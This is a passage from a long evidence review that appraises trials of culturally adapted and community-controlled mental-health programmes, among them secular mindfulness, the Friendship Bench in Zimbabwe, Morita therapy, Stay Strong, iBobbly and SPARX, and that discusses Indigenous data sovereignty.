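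The statistics do not support the confidence of the headline on the university press office's account, *Mindfulness can make you selfish* (2021). In the first study, the researchers formed their hypothesis after collecting the data. They also used a method that assumes the spread of the counts is small relative to their average, which is unlikely when some students stuffed no envelopes and one stuffed 158. In the second study, the very small margins of error come from a correction that groups students by academic term, which is unreliable with only two terms. With 325 students, 30% of whom volunteered, a standard calculation gives a margin of error more than ten times as large, so the difference between the "I" and "we" groups could easily be chance.

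Poulin, Ministero and colleagues (2025), in *Trait Mindfulness and Prosocial Behavior*, found a similar pattern among 149 people. Those who were naturally more mindful stuffed more envelopes if they identified strongly with groups. The study measured mindfulness rather than teaching it, so it can't show that mindfulness caused the helping.

The main evidence on the other side is a meta-analysis. *Does Mindfulness Training Without Explicit Ethics-Based Instruction Promote Prosocial Behaviors?* (Berry et al., 2020) pooled 29 results from 3,100 people and found that secular training increased helping, with an average effect of 0.43. Some of the comparison groups did nothing, which probably inflates the figure. The meta-analysis is still much better evidence than two studies from one university, and it makes it unlikely that secular mindfulness generally makes people selfish. It may still make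 some people selfish, which an average could hide.

Furnell and colleagues tested the doctrines that secular courses dropped by randomly assigning 41 students at a British university in China to one of two openly Buddhist courses. The courses were identical for five weeks. For the last three, one group continued with ethics, including compassion, while the other studied impermanence, attachment and interdependence. By the end, the second group felt more connected to other people and signed more online petitions for good causes, but the groups did not differ reliably in whether they gave away a raffle ticket to charity. Each group had only about 20 students and the lead researcher taught both, so this is only a hint that no-self and interdependence matter more than moral instruction. Only three of the 41 called themselves Buddhists, so students evidently did not need to share the religion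 to take the course.

### Has anyone been wronged?

Larger experiments could settle most of these questions about stress and helping, but not whether Americans wronged Buddhism by taking a practice and dropping its purpose. Even if secular mindfulness made everyone calmer and more generous, a Buddhist could still say that it keeps people comfortable in a life the Buddha taught them to see through. If it made people selfish, that would be a reason to change the recordings, but it would not show that anyone had stolen the practice.

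Whether it was wrong to adapt Buddhist practice this way depends partly on who could have given permission. Buddhism has no single authority. Thich Nhat Hanh and other respected teachers approved of Kabat-Zinn's work, and he learned the practice from teachers who wanted to spread it. But permission to teach meditation to Americans did not obviously include permission to sell it as a sleep aid. Kabat-Zinn writes of a "universal dharma" that belongs to all human beings. If he is right, nobody needed permission. Many Buddhists agree that the dharma is universal but may not agree that it survives without the precepts.

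The Buddhist monk Matthieu Ricard, whom the Buffalo researchers quote, has pointed out that a sniper needs a kind of mindfulness. An experiment can show whether meditation makes someone a better shot, but saying that it is a misuse to teach meditation for that purpose takes an ethical judgment, which most non-Buddhists could make too.

### Mindfulness for Muslim and international students

People of other religions can use the secular form, an advantage its Buddhist critics rarely mention. A course that taught no-self as doctrine would conflict with the Islamic belief that each person has a soul that answers to God. Some adapters have gone further and given mindfulness a new religious setting. *Culturally Adapting an Internet-Delivered Mindfulness Intervention for Indonesian University Students* (2023) lists Islamic ideas that resemble mindfulness, such as *khushu* (humility and presence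 of mind in prayer), *sabr* (patience) and *dhikr* (remembrance of God).

Sarfraz and colleagues mostly made surface adaptations. They translated a British self-help book into Urdu, shortened the readings, changed the metaphors and added an introductory recording. The researcher who led the study then taught the eight-week course over Zoom. The team randomly assigned 156 students in Pakistan to the course or a waiting list but let a few switch groups on request, which left 80 in the course and 76 on the waiting list. Thirty-two students completed the course, attending seven of the eight sessions on average. They said the facilitator and the group helped them continue. Some found sitting in silence uncomfortable, and a few could not find a quiet place at home.

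The course group ended with much less distress than the waiting list. But only about 36 of the 80 students on the course answered the final mental health questionnaires, compared with 52 of the 76 on the waiting list, and most of those who did not answer had left the course. The result therefore describes the students who liked the course enough to stay, much like the analysis of people who finished Step-by-Step in Germany and Sweden.

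Programmes with explicitly Islamic content have produced some very favourable results. *Rethinking pathways to well-being* (2025) cites a review which concluded that Islamic versions of mindfulness improve mental health more than standard ones. *Faith Practices Reduce Perinatal Anxiety and Depression in Muslim Women* (2022) describes a trial in which pregnant women who took an Islamic mindfulness course ended about 12 points lower on anxiety and 10 points lower on depression than women who had CBT. The Duke trial of religious and secular CBT found a difference of a third of a point on the same kind of depression scale. A 10-point gap between two active treatments is hard to believe without replication. The trial of Islamic mindfulness also can't show what the Islamic content added, because the comparison group had CBT, not ordinary mindfulness.

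The adapted versions can also be very different from meditation. The course in *Feasibility of Modified Mindfulness Training Program for Antenatal Depression and Perceived Stress* (2025), for pregnant women in Pakistan who hoped for a boy, drew on Islamic teaching about exercise, self-care, patience, food and worship. It may well have helped, but readers can learn little about what the women did from the label "mindfulness".

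International students have no common culture to which a course can be adapted. Balci and colleagues translated a German online course into English for 40 students from 25 countries who were studying in Germany, Austria or Switzerland. The researchers gave the characters names such as Hua, Andrew and Farah, added worries about foreign universities and presented the course as stress management to avoid stigma. A psychologist sent written feedback after each module. Of the 20 students who got the course immediately, eight finished at least five of its seven modules and four did not finish the first.

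Anxiety and wellbeing improved more among the students who took the course than among those on the waiting list, but stress and depression did not. Only ten of the 20 answered the final questionnaires, so even the improvements are uncertain. Balci and colleagues suggest that acceptance and attention to the present moment may be common to all human beings and need no adaptation. Kabat-Zinn believed something similar about the dharma. Testing the idea would require a trial that gave some of the students the course in plain English translation, without the new characters and worries.

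## Trials of programmes built locally

A community can also build its own programme instead of adapting someone else's. The best-tested example is the Friendship Bench in Zimbabwe, where older women counsel people on wooden benches outside clinics. Its main technique came from the United States, though, so it is hard to say what counts as local.

### What is local about the Friendship Bench

In 2005 a government operation left many people in Mbare, a township in Harare, without homes or livelihoods. Local representatives asked for a mental-health service that would cost the clinics nothing extra and not take up their crowded rooms. *Problem-solving therapy for depression and common mental disorders in Zimbabwe* (Chibanda, Mesu and colleagues, 2011) describes the resulting service. Its counsellors were health promoters who already visited people at home, and whom residents called *ambuya utano*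 (grandmother health provider). The psychiatrist Dixon Chibanda, who founded the project, first called the seat used for counselling the "mental health bench", and nobody wanted to sit on it. The grandmothers told him to change the name, according to *Scaling friendship* (Humphreys, 2025).

The first session has three parts with Shona names: *kuvhura pfungwa* (opening the mind), *kusimudzira* (uplifting) and *kusimbisa* (strengthening). The counsellor asks questions until the client has set out her problems. The client picks one, and together they look for a solution she could manage and agree on a plan. In later sessions they review what happened and revise the plan. This is problem-solving therapy, which the American psychologists Thomas D'Zurilla and Marvin Goldfried described in 1971.

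Other parts of the programme came from Mbare. In the pilot, the counsellor visited the client's home once or twice and prayed with the family for 15 to 30 minutes, as health promoters there already did. She could refer the poorest clients to a peanut-butter business or a recycling project.

Chibanda and colleagues call the therapy "locally adapted", so one could also class the Friendship Bench as an imported treatment with a deep adaptation. The better reason to call it local is that people in Zimbabwe made the decisions. Residents of Mbare asked for the service, and a Zimbabwean team chose a technique to suit the request. In Lebanon, by contrast, WHO supplied a finished programme, Step-by-Step, and local groups proposed changes to it.

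### The 2016 trial

Chibanda, Weiss and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of a primary care-based psychological intervention on symptoms*, randomly assigned 24 Harare clinics to offer the Friendship Bench or improved usual care. They randomised clinics rather than individual patients because the programme involved training a clinic's staff. All 573 participants had scored at least 9 out of 14 on the Shona Symptom Questionnaire. Of these, 86% were women, about 42% had HIV, and 70% reported violence or upheaval at home.

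Both groups started with an average Shona score of about 10.5. After six months, the average was 3.8 at the Friendship Bench clinics and 8.9 at the others. The adjusted difference was 4.9 points, with a plausible range of 4.1 to 5.6. On the PHQ-9, 14% of the Friendship Bench group and 50% of the comparison group scored above the cut-off. Humphreys describes this as 86% against 50% achieving "remission", but people qualified for the trial by their Shona score, so some may never have been above the PHQ-9 cut-off.

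Only 9% of participants were missing at the end, far fewer than in the Step-by-Step trials, so dropout cannot explain a gap this large. But the trial tested several kinds of support together. After four sessions, clients could join a weekly group called Circle Kubatana Tose ("holding hands together"), where they talked while crocheting bags to sell. Counsellors also phoned or visited people who missed a session. The comparison group got a nurse's assessment, brief counselling, the option of medication and a few supportive messages. The trial therefore can't separate the effects of solving problems, the grandmothers' attention, the group and the income.

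Later results from Zimbabwe are weaker. *A guide to selecting psychological interventions* (Rangel, Brown and colleagues, 2025) lists a second randomised trial, published in 2023, among people with HIV. Although 88% attended all six sessions, the programme had no reliable benefit for depression or local symptoms of distress after 12 months. *Effect of a brief psychological intervention for common mental disorders* (Simms, Abas and colleagues, 2024) reports a non-randomised study that found a difference of 1.9 points on the Shona questionnaire, but no reliable difference in depression or anxiety.

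### From three clinics to a national service

By March 2025 the grandmothers had seen more than 624,000 people, according to Humphreys, and Chibanda was handing the service over to the health ministry. Friendship Bench itself had counted 1,290,861 clients in Zimbabwe by October 2026. The programme has been part of the national mental-health plan since 2024, according to Health Policy Watch's *How A Wooden Bench And 14 Grandmothers Helped Transform Mental Health Care* (2026). *From Zimbabwe To The World* (2026) reports a cost of $13 to $16.50 per client.

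Multiplying those client numbers by the trial's result would probably overstate the programme's benefit. Trial participants attended a median of five sessions, but in the clinics' routine records for 2010 to 2014, Abas and colleagues found that 48% of patients came to the bench only once and under 6% had four or more sessions there. The records left out sessions in people's homes, so actual attendance was higher. Some people may also want only one useful conversation.

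### The chat version

Inuka ("arise" in Swahili) delivers the method by text chat with a trained lay counsellor. The electronics company Philips built the prototype with the University of Zimbabwe. The chat keeps the problem-solving steps but leaves out the bench and the prayer, and in practice it doesn't involve the grandmothers.

*A community health volunteer delivered problem-solving therapy mobile application* (Doukani, van Dalen and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of the application in Kenya. Participants came to a health centre, borrowed a phone and typed to a volunteer, who sat in another part of the building so that they would not meet. Of the 80 people who agreed to take part, 60 answered the questionnaires after four weeks, and their symptoms had fallen. The study had no comparison group.

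In Zimbabwe, Dambi, Norman and colleagues (2022), in *A Digital Mental Health Intervention (Inuka) for Common Mental Health Disorders*, planned to randomly assign people to Inuka or to counselling on WhatsApp. They dropped random assignment because most people wanted Inuka; 130 chose it and 43 chose WhatsApp. Inuka's attraction was that counsellors and clients were anonymous to each other. The counsellors were 18 to 25 years old, and the clients were about 24 on average.

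The final analysis included only 45 of the 130 Inuka users and 31 of the 43 WhatsApp users. In the averages Dambi and colleagues report, PHQ-9 depression scores fell by 3.5 points in both groups, although they describe the fall as greater with WhatsApp. The WhatsApp group started and finished with higher scores. These results are no good reason to prefer either, and without an untreated group, the study can't show whether chatting helped.

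*Piloting a Digital App Based on the Friendship Bench* (Lakis, Sherally and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot of Inuka in Gaza and the West Bank. Recruitment began in August 2023, two months before the war. Five of the 70 people who enrolled completed the programme, so the pilot could not show whether the programme worked. The coaches followed the method, covering all five steps in 35 of the 37 conversations the researchers could assess.

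These pilots complicate the usual explanation of why the Friendship Bench works. Patients in Harare told Abas and colleagues that they valued counsellors who shared their troubles and seemed almost like family, but young Zimbabweans online preferred a stranger. A locally built service that suits older people may therefore put off younger people in the same country.

### Does it work away from Zimbabwe?

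When another country adopts the Friendship Bench, the programme needs adapting like any other import. Tran, Nong and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptation of a Problem-solving Program (Friendship Bench) to Treat Common Mental Disorders*, prepared it for people with HIV at methadone clinics in Hanoi. They interviewed patients, relatives and clinic directors, shortened the 23-chapter manual, and replaced the case stories and pictures. They kept the problem-solving steps but replaced the Shona questionnaire with one that researchers had already checked in Vietnam.

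A pilot trial, described in *An adapted Friendship Bench counseling intervention*, then randomly assigned 75 patients to a professional counsellor, a peer counsellor or improved usual care. A later paper on HIV in Vietnam, *Injecting drug use worsens the quality of life in HIV-HCV co-infected patients*, reports fewer mental disorders and high attendance. With about 25 people per group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations. It is still some evidence that the method can work elsewhere without grandmothers as counsellors or the Shona language.

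*A Mixed-Methods Process Evaluation* followed 156 HIV patients with mild depression in Malawi. Most started the therapy the same day, but nobody finished six sessions within two months, and only 13 did within six months. The problem was staffing. The clinics' own counsellors were often out in the field, so a counsellor employed by the study gave more than half of the sessions.

Other places have borrowed the idea more loosely. New York has put orange benches in Harlem, Brooklyn and the Bronx, and the city says it is "drawing inspiration" from Zimbabwe, according to ABC News' *A bench and a grandmother's ear*. Research has lagged behind this spread. *Evaluating implementation research outcomes for a task-sharing mental health intervention*, a review of how services put the programme into practice, found seven studies up to the end of 2023, all from Zimbabwe.

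### Kenya, China and Japan

Other locally originated programmes mix home-grown and borrowed parts differently.

| Programme | Borrowed | Local |
|---|---|---|
| Friendship Bench, Zimbabwe | Problem-solving steps, activity planning | Counsellors, Shona terms, prayer |
| Shamiri, Kenya | Exercises from American psychology | Kenyan founder, young group leaders |
| Taoist cognitive therapy, China | The step-by-step examination of beliefs | The beliefs it teaches |
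| Morita therapy, Japan | Some ideas from Western rest cures | Theory, aim and stages |

Shamiri ("thrive" in Swahili) is a four-week group course for secondary-school students, led by recent school-leavers. The leaders teach that people can change, have students practise gratitude and write about their values, and avoid talk of mental illness. In a trial that Osborn, Venturo-Conerly and colleagues published in 2021, 413 Kenyan students with raised symptoms took either Shamiri or a study-skills course of the same length. Shamiri reduced depression symptoms more, with an effect size of 0.35 at the end of the course and 0.45 seven months later. This was a stricter test than comparison with a waiting list, because both groups got attention from a young leader. In 2020 the same researchers had reported an effect size of 0.50 for depression from a single session on a computer, though that trial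 had only 103 students and followed them for two weeks.

Chinese Taoist cognitive therapy keeps the form of CBT but changes the beliefs it teaches. A therapist identifies the source of stress, explores the patient's values and ways of coping, and then teaches Taoist principles such as limiting one's desires, not competing and following nature. Therapists using Western CBT more often ask whether a thought is accurate. Zhang, Young and colleagues (2002) randomly assigned 143 Chinese patients with generalised anxiety to this therapy, a tranquilliser or both. The drug worked within a month but its benefit had gone by six months, while the therapy worked slowly and its benefit lasted. The trial had no ordinary CBT group, so it is unclear whether the Taoist content helped.

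Morita therapy differs most from the programmes in earlier sections. The Japanese psychiatrist Shoma Morita developed it around 1919 for anxious patients who, he thought, made themselves worse by fighting their feelings. In its original hospital form, patients spend about a week alone in bed, then do light work, then heavier work, and then return to ordinary life. They learn *arugamama*, accepting things as they are, and do what needs doing while still anxious. A patient who dreads a meeting would go to it without first trying to calm down.

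Outpatients in Morita therapy often keep a diary on which the therapist writes comments, which would be easy to do online. The trial evidence is mostly for therapy in person. In a pilot in England, Sugg, Richards and Frost (2018) randomly assigned 68 people with depression to Morita therapy plus usual care or to usual care alone. About two-thirds of the Morita group recovered, compared with 30% of those who received usual care alone. The trial was small, but it suggests that a therapy from Japan can suit some English patients.

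### The missing comparison

No trial seems yet to have randomly assigned people to either a locally originated programme or an imported one adapted for the same place. Comparisons across separate trials depend on how the effects are standardised. Step-by-Step had an effect of 0.61 on depression among Syrians in Lebanon after three months. To compare the Friendship Bench with it, its 4.9-point effect has to be divided by a standard deviation. At the start of the trial the standard deviation was only 1.33, because nobody with a score below 9 could join, and dividing by it gives an effect of about 3.7. By the end scores had spread out, and the published margins of error imply a standard deviation of roughly 4.5, which gives an effect of about 1.1. The Friendship Bench's effect is therefore either about six times as large as Step-by-Step's or not quite twice as large, depending on which standard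 deviation is used.

Even the lower figure would not show that local programmes work better. The Friendship Bench trial used face-to-face sessions, a different questionnaire and a different comparison group, and it lost far fewer participants. Results can differ just as much between trials of a single programme. In the trials Rangel and colleagues list, the group version of Problem Management Plus, a short WHO programme, reduced depression after three months in Pakistan and Nepal but had no reliable benefit after a year in Jordan. The two randomised trials of the Friendship Bench also had conflicting results.

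A fair test could assign Harare clinics to either the Friendship Bench or a Zimbabwean adaptation of Problem Management Plus, with the same women giving the same number of sessions. The 2016 trial used 24 clinics and was designed to detect a difference of 0.75. Detecting a difference of 0.2 in the same way would take about 340 clinics, 14 times as many, but Harare has only 42. Using the same women would also equalise the trust that supporters think is the main advantage of a local programme, so the trial could not measure that advantage.

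### Trust against time

Supporters of local programmes can point to the renamed bench, since a team from abroad might have kept the first name and concluded that Zimbabweans did not want therapy. They can also point to Mbare, where people go to the health workers' homes for help at all hours. The Shamiri Institute argues that a shortage of local researchers may make treatments less effective. It looked at 15 trials of psychological treatments for adolescents in poorer countries and found that only a third of the authors worked at institutions there. The argument is plausible, but counting authors cannot test it.

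The main reasons to import a programme are that it saves time and uses components that are already known. Chibanda and colleagues trace the Friendship Bench to 20 years of community research. The Hanoi team went from its first interviews in 2018 to a draft manual in about four years, because the method already existed. A government with almost no psychologists may reasonably prefer four years to 20. It could also do as Chibanda's team did, importing the technique and letting local people decide nearly everything else.

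### Do they all share the same ingredients?

One view is that the argument over origins matters little because most programmes that work share a few elements: someone who listens, an explanation that gives hope, a problem broken into steps, and a plan to act. *Lay-delivered talk therapies for adults affected by humanitarian crises* (Ryan, Bauer and colleagues, 2021) offers some support. It reviewed 23 studies of therapy by lay workers, mostly built on CBT techniques, and every evaluation of effectiveness found a benefit for at least one disorder.

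But Ryan and colleagues included only therapies with a manual and earlier evidence behind them, so a programme with very different ingredients was unlikely to be included. Developers also copy one another. The Friendship Bench team chose problem-solving therapy partly because others had already tested it. When two programmes share a technique for this reason, they are not independent evidence that the technique is what makes them effective.

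Morita therapy is more informative because it is older than CBT and has a different theory. It also has patients act before they feel ready, much as behavioural activation does, which suggests that this ingredient is useful in more than one culture. Behavioural activation schedules activity to improve mood, whereas a Morita patient who is back at work but still anxious has met the therapy's aim. A depression questionnaire would therefore record only part of the benefit of Morita therapy.

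## Programmes designed and controlled by Indigenous communities

The Friendship Bench counts as local mainly because Zimbabweans made the decisions. Many Indigenous communities in Australia, New Zealand and North America now demand the same control, after generations in which governments and universities decided what was good for them. They want to choose a programme's goal, be able to stop it, and own what it produces.

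### Who decides

Researchers call programmes "co-designed" or "community-led" rather freely, so it helps to ask who holds each power.

| | Consultation | Co-design | Community control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal? | Researchers or funders | Both, often within limits a funder has set | A body that answers to the community |
| Who can veto? | Researchers or funders | Usually the institution that holds the grant | The community body |
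| Who owns the data and product? | The institution | Usually the institution, unless a contract says otherwise | The community body |

*Use and uptake of web-based therapeutic interventions amongst Indigenous populations* includes a clear case of consultation. Non-Indigenous researchers at Australia's national science agency wanted to adapt an existing phone course for heart patients. They asked Indigenous health services and heart specialists what to change, and hired an Indigenous production company.

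BRAVE, a series of text messages for Native American teenagers and young adults, comes much closer to community control. According to *Text Messaging Intervention for Mental Wellness*, the Northwest Portland Area Indian Health Board, a non-profit that represents 43 tribes, designed the programme, recruited the participants and sent the texts, but a university laboratory in Colorado led data collection and analysis.

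### A model that begins with kin and country

Many Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people, the Indigenous peoples of Australia, speak of "social and emotional wellbeing" rather than mental health. In a 2014 account by Graham Gee and colleagues, wellbeing depends on a person's connections to body, mind and emotions, family and kin, community, culture, country, and spirit and ancestors. Country means the land and waters to which a people belongs. Events such as dispossession can damage these connections for generations.

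On this view, symptom relief is only part of wellbeing. Someone who moves to a city, sleeps better and loses touch with her relatives would be a success in a depression trial, but under this model the lost ties would be a harm.

*The stay strong app as a self-management tool for first nations people* traces the app to two decades of work in the Northern Territory with First Nations advisers, who favoured stories, art and a "whole of life" view of health. A health worker and a client use it to talk first about the client's family, then about strengths and worries, before choosing a goal and the steps towards it. A standard CBT course opens instead with symptoms and the cycle of thoughts, feelings and actions. In Stay Strong, being far from country can count as a worry even if it hasn't caused a symptom, and the goal might be a visit home.

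### iBobbly and suicidal thoughts

iBobbly departs less from ordinary therapy. The Black Dog Institute, a mental-health research centre in Sydney, developed it with Aboriginal people in the Kimberley, a remote region of north-western Australia. It uses acceptance-based therapy, which teaches people to notice painful thoughts without obeying them and to act on what they value. Users assess how they feel, learn ways of handling thoughts and draw up an action plan. Artists from Broome made most of the pictures, young people there helped choose the wording, and users can pick a male or female voice. *Expanding our understanding of digital mental health interventions for Indigenous youth* adds that the recordings were meant to help people who read little and to follow cultural protocol.

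*Ibobbly mobile health intervention for suicide prevention in Australian Indigenous youth* (Tighe, Shand and Ridani, 2017) reports a trial with 61 people aged 18 to 35. Half got the app for six weeks and half waited. Suicidal thinking, the main outcome, fell in the app group, but not reliably more than on the waiting list. The published statistics imply a benefit of roughly 0.3 standard deviations, and a trial this small can reliably detect only effects of about 0.7 or more. The app did reduce depression by 0.71 standard deviations and distress by 0.65, though the plausible range for each effect runs from just above zero to about 1.2.

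Tighe, Shand and colleagues (2020), in *Usage and Acceptability of the iBobbly App*, studied 13 users and found no reliable link between minutes spent on the app and improvement. Users said it spared them some of the shame of asking for help, which complicates any claim that an app built on kinship should involve the family. Some doubted that it could support people with severe problems.

### Stay Strong on dialysis wards

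The largest trial of Stay Strong involved Indigenous people with kidney failure in Alice Springs and Darwin. Dingwall, Sweet and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness of Wellbeing Intervention for Chronic Kidney Disease (WICKD)*, randomly assigned 156 patients to Stay Strong, an app about hepatitis B, or usual care. Patients given either app had two sessions of about 20 minutes with a researcher. Only 18% of patients spoke English as a first language, so the team recorded the questionnaires in 11 local languages. Few patients dropped out, whereas high dropout was the main weakness of the Step-by-Step studies.

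After three months, distress had fallen by 2.5 points on a 50-point scale in the hepatitis group and had not fallen in the other two. The hepatitis group did 3.2 points better than the Stay Strong group, although it had started out more distressed and so had more room to improve. Stay Strong was at best about three points better than usual care, which is less than the five-point difference the researchers had decided in advance would matter to patients.

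Dingwall and colleagues put more weight on patients who began with high distress, among whom both apps seemed to help, but the scores for that group don't support this very well.

| Patients with high distress at the start | Start | 3 months | 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay Strong | 29.6 | 26.8 | 22.7 |
| Hepatitis B app, then Stay Strong | 31.9 | 26.1 | 23.7 |
| Usual care, then Stay Strong | 31.8 | 25.6 | 27.5 |

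The usual-care patients improved by six points in the first three months, before anyone had shown them an app, possibly because people selected for a high score tend to score lower the next time. The evidence that the apps helped with depression is somewhat stronger. Among patients with high depression scores, both app groups improved by about four points in three months while the usual-care group got slightly worse, but the usual-care group had only 13 people. If the apps did help, the most likely reason is that somebody sat down and talked with the patients, since one of the apps was about hepatitis B, which has little to do with wellbeing.

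The weak result may have a simpler explanation. Most dialysis patients from remote communities have to move to town for treatment, away from kin and country. Under the model, this separation is a large part of what is wrong, and goal-setting on a tablet cannot bring treatment closer to home.

Evidence on an Indigenous version of a standard course is also inconclusive. *The Effectiveness, Facilitators, and Barriers of Digital Mental Health Services* (Zhai, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 22 Australian studies, one of which covered 780 Indigenous users of the national online clinic MindSpot. Patients who chose the Indigenous course improved about as much as those who chose the general one, but this may be because each patient picked the course that suited them.

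### SPARX and Māori teenagers

SPARX, from New Zealand, is a fantasy game that teaches CBT to teenagers. Players create a character and travel through seven provinces, fighting flying creatures called GNATs (gloomy negative automatic thoughts) that shout insults such as "you're a loser". According to *The Design and Relevance of a Computerized Gamified Depression Therapy Program*, its developers wanted it to appeal to all young New Zealanders and took advice from young people of every ethnicity. SPARX is therefore closer to a programme for everyone that Māori helped to shape than to a Māori programme.

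The Māori teenagers interviewed for *Indigenous Adolescents' Perception of an eMental Health Program (SPARX)* (Shepherd, Merry and colleagues, 2018) liked being able to give their characters Māori designs. Matthew Shepherd, who led the study, belongs to the Ngāti Tama tribe. In a 2012 trial with 187 adolescents, SPARX did at least as well as usual care, and Shepherd found in an analysis that it was at least as effective for Māori as for others.

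The government then paid to make SPARX free online. In *Nationwide Implementation of Unguided Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Adolescent Depression*, Fleming, Lucassen and colleagues report that 21,310 teenagers registered between 2014 and 2021, 3,354 (16%) of them Māori. They call this strong uptake, but Māori make up more than a fifth of the country's teenagers. Only 58% of the Māori who registered opened the game, compared with 65% of New Zealand Europeans. For the first few years the game needed a computer and a large download, which probably shut out many teenagers who had only a phone. Of everyone who started, 3.1% finished, compared with 60% in the trial.

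A company at the University of Auckland holds the intellectual property in SPARX and would share any income from sales abroad with the university department and the developers. Judged by ownership, SPARX is therefore a university product, even though Māori teenagers like it.

### Trials with Native Americans

Aimee Campbell's team in the United States adapted an existing computer course for addiction, the Therapeutic Education System. *Workshop on Implementation Science and Digital Therapeutics for Behavioral Health* describes a pilot in which Native American patients found the information useful but its presentation culturally remote. The team then revised the course with help from likely Native users, who could change how it taught but not its purpose, which researchers had already set. The team tested the revised version in a randomised trial published in 2023. The course appears to be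 the addiction programme in Tandon and colleagues' review that 49% of participants did not finish.

BRAVE, a trial run by a tribal organisation, was far larger than most in this field. *Recruiting and Engaging American Indian and Alaska Native Teens and Young Adults* (Stephens, Peterson and colleagues, 2020) describes how it enrolled 1,030 people aged 15 to 24 through social media and text messages. Some received eight weeks of messages about mental health, seeking help and cultural pride, and the others received messages about science and technology.

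In *Virtual Culturally Grounded Interventions for Substance Use*, a trial published in August 2026, D'Amico, Dickerson and colleagues randomly assigned 541 young Native Americans from more than 200 tribes to one of two online programmes. The participants lived in cities, many of them far from their tribes. The fuller programme had three workshops and a monthly wellness circle. The workshops combined counselling on drink and drugs with storytelling, a prayer and sage ceremony, and cooking Three Sisters Stew together. The other programme was a single workshop on opioids, pain and wellness. Native facilitators led both. An intertribal ethics board had to approve the study, and the researchers worked with a board of Elders. They gave everyone some cultural programming because many Native communities think it unfair to leave half the participants with nothing.

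Over a year, the fuller programme did better than the single workshop on three of 19 outcomes: the amount of cannabis people used, the time they spent with cannabis users, and anxiety. Chance alone would produce about one such result. The article also emphasises that only the fuller programme's participants drank significantly less often, but the difference between the two groups' declines was about as large as its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. The fuller programme offered more contact than the single workshop, and a third of those assigned to it attended no workshop.

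Feelings of cultural connection did not change in either group, though the programme was supposed to strengthen them. The questionnaire measured a general sense of belonging to a community, so it may not have captured what a ceremony or a recipe meant to someone who had grown up without either.

### Who owns what an app records

Indigenous data sovereignty is the principle that Indigenous peoples have a right to govern data about their members, knowledge and lands. This right belongs to the group, whereas ordinary privacy law protects individual users. First Nations in Canada developed the OCAP principles after a royal commission reported in 1996, as *Promoting self-determined Indigenous data governance in Canada* recounts. An international group later wrote the CARE principles, which *Competing interests*, an article on digital health, presents as a complement to rules that encourage scientists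 to share data openly. Neither set was written for therapy apps, but if applied to one, they would require roughly the following.

| Principle | What it would require of an app |
|---|---|
| **OCAP:** Ownership | The community owns the pooled information about its members |
| Control | A community body approves what the app collects and every later study |
| Access | The community can see and use its own results |
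| Possession | The data sit on servers run by the community or by someone it has chosen |
| **CARE:** Collective benefit | Findings help the community, for example in arguing for a clinic |
| Authority to control | The community also governs the stories, art and knowledge in the app |
| Responsibility | Developers account for how they use the data and train local people to manage them |
| Ethics | The community's own values decide what counts as harm, including from later uses |

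Ontario has a working example of Indigenous control over health data. The Chiefs of Ontario, who represent 133 First Nations, have an agreement with the institute that holds the province's health records, according to *Indigenous Peoples' Data During COVID-19*. Researchers need permission from an Indigenous committee to use records that identify people as Indigenous. Communities also help interpret the results and decide how to publish them, according to *Indigenous and Tribal Peoples Data Governance in Health Research*. Few wellbeing programmes in Australia give communities this much control. Between 14 and 18 of the 22 studies that Zhai and colleagues reviewed fell short on formal agreements to protect the knowledge that First Nations people had shared.

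Collective ownership can conflict with a user's privacy. iBobbly asked users for their first name, year of birth, postcode and contact details under a promise of complete confidentiality. In a settlement of 300 people, a postcode and a birth year might be enough to identify someone, and a young man may have chosen the app so that nobody he knew would find out he was seeking help. A community body could own pooled figures without seeing individual records, though even pooled figures can identify people in a small enough place.

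When people from 200 tribes join the same online workshop, it is also unclear which body should own their data. The Métis, one of Canada's three recognised Indigenous peoples, have written their own data principles because the First Nations principles did not fit them.

### Unrecorded benefits and short grants

Trials mostly measure outcomes for individuals. *Web-Based Application for Reducing Methamphetamine Use* (2025) tested an app designed with Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander advisers, and measured days of drug use, dependence, distress, help-seeking and days lost from normal activities. These measures would not capture benefits such as a reconciled family, paid work for local people who draw, record and translate, or a health service learning to run its own programme. Supporters of community control are right that such benefits go uncounted, so their size is unknown. Researchers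 could ask a community beforehand what it hopes will change and measure that alongside symptoms.

Few programmes last long enough for this, and controlling an app does little for a community that cannot pay for its upkeep. In *Social and emotional wellbeing self-help app designed for First Nations Peoples*, the health insurer nib describes a three-year partnership to support iBobbly from late 2018. nib reported over 6,000 users by December 2021. A second trial of the app, with more than 400 people, ended in August 2019, but its full results do not seem to have been published. eMHPrac's *iBobbly [Discontinued]*, a page for health workers, now lists the app as closed, without a date or reason. SPARX lasted at least seven years under a government contract.

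### Is control owed whatever the trials show?

The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) says that Indigenous peoples have the right to help determine the health programmes that affect them and, as far as possible, to run them through their own institutions. Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States voted against it and later endorsed it. On this view of Indigenous rights, a programme that teaches young people how to understand grief or family duty is part of how a people governs itself. A tribe should not need a trial to justify running its own services, just as a town doesn't have to prove that its children will read better before it may elect a school board.

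The people most at risk from an untested tool are members of the community that controls it. Tighe, Shand and Ridani put youth suicide in Australian Indigenous communities at four times the national youth rate. Someone who relies on an app that does not work may put off asking for other help. eMHPrac still states on its page that iBobbly has been proven to reduce suicidal thinking, but the only published trial found no reliable advantage over a waiting list. Local artists and voices could make people more likely to believe such a claim, whether or not it is true.

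The first argument is about who should decide, and the second is about what a good decision requires. A community body with real control can insist on a trial, choose which outcomes it measures and refuse a design that leaves half the participants with nothing. Outsiders who bring in an app that nobody has tested in the Kimberley have no better claim to skip the evidence than a community that develops its own.

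Community control and the need for evidence conflict when a community body wants to offer something risky and refuses to have it tested. For cooking classes and storytelling, the community's right to decide seems enough, because little can go wrong. An app for people thinking about suicide needs evidence whoever owns it, because each user has a claim to safety that no council can waive for them.

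## The charge of psychological imperialism and the replies

Indigenous communities that demand control over a programme usually still want one, but other critics doubt that programmes should be exported at all. They accuse the exporters of psychological imperialism, meaning that Western psychology replaces other peoples' ways of understanding suffering and the self. Their main target is the global mental health movement, the researchers, charities and officials who have tried since the 2000s to bring treatment to poorer countries. WHO's Step-by-Step is part of that effort.

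### The movement

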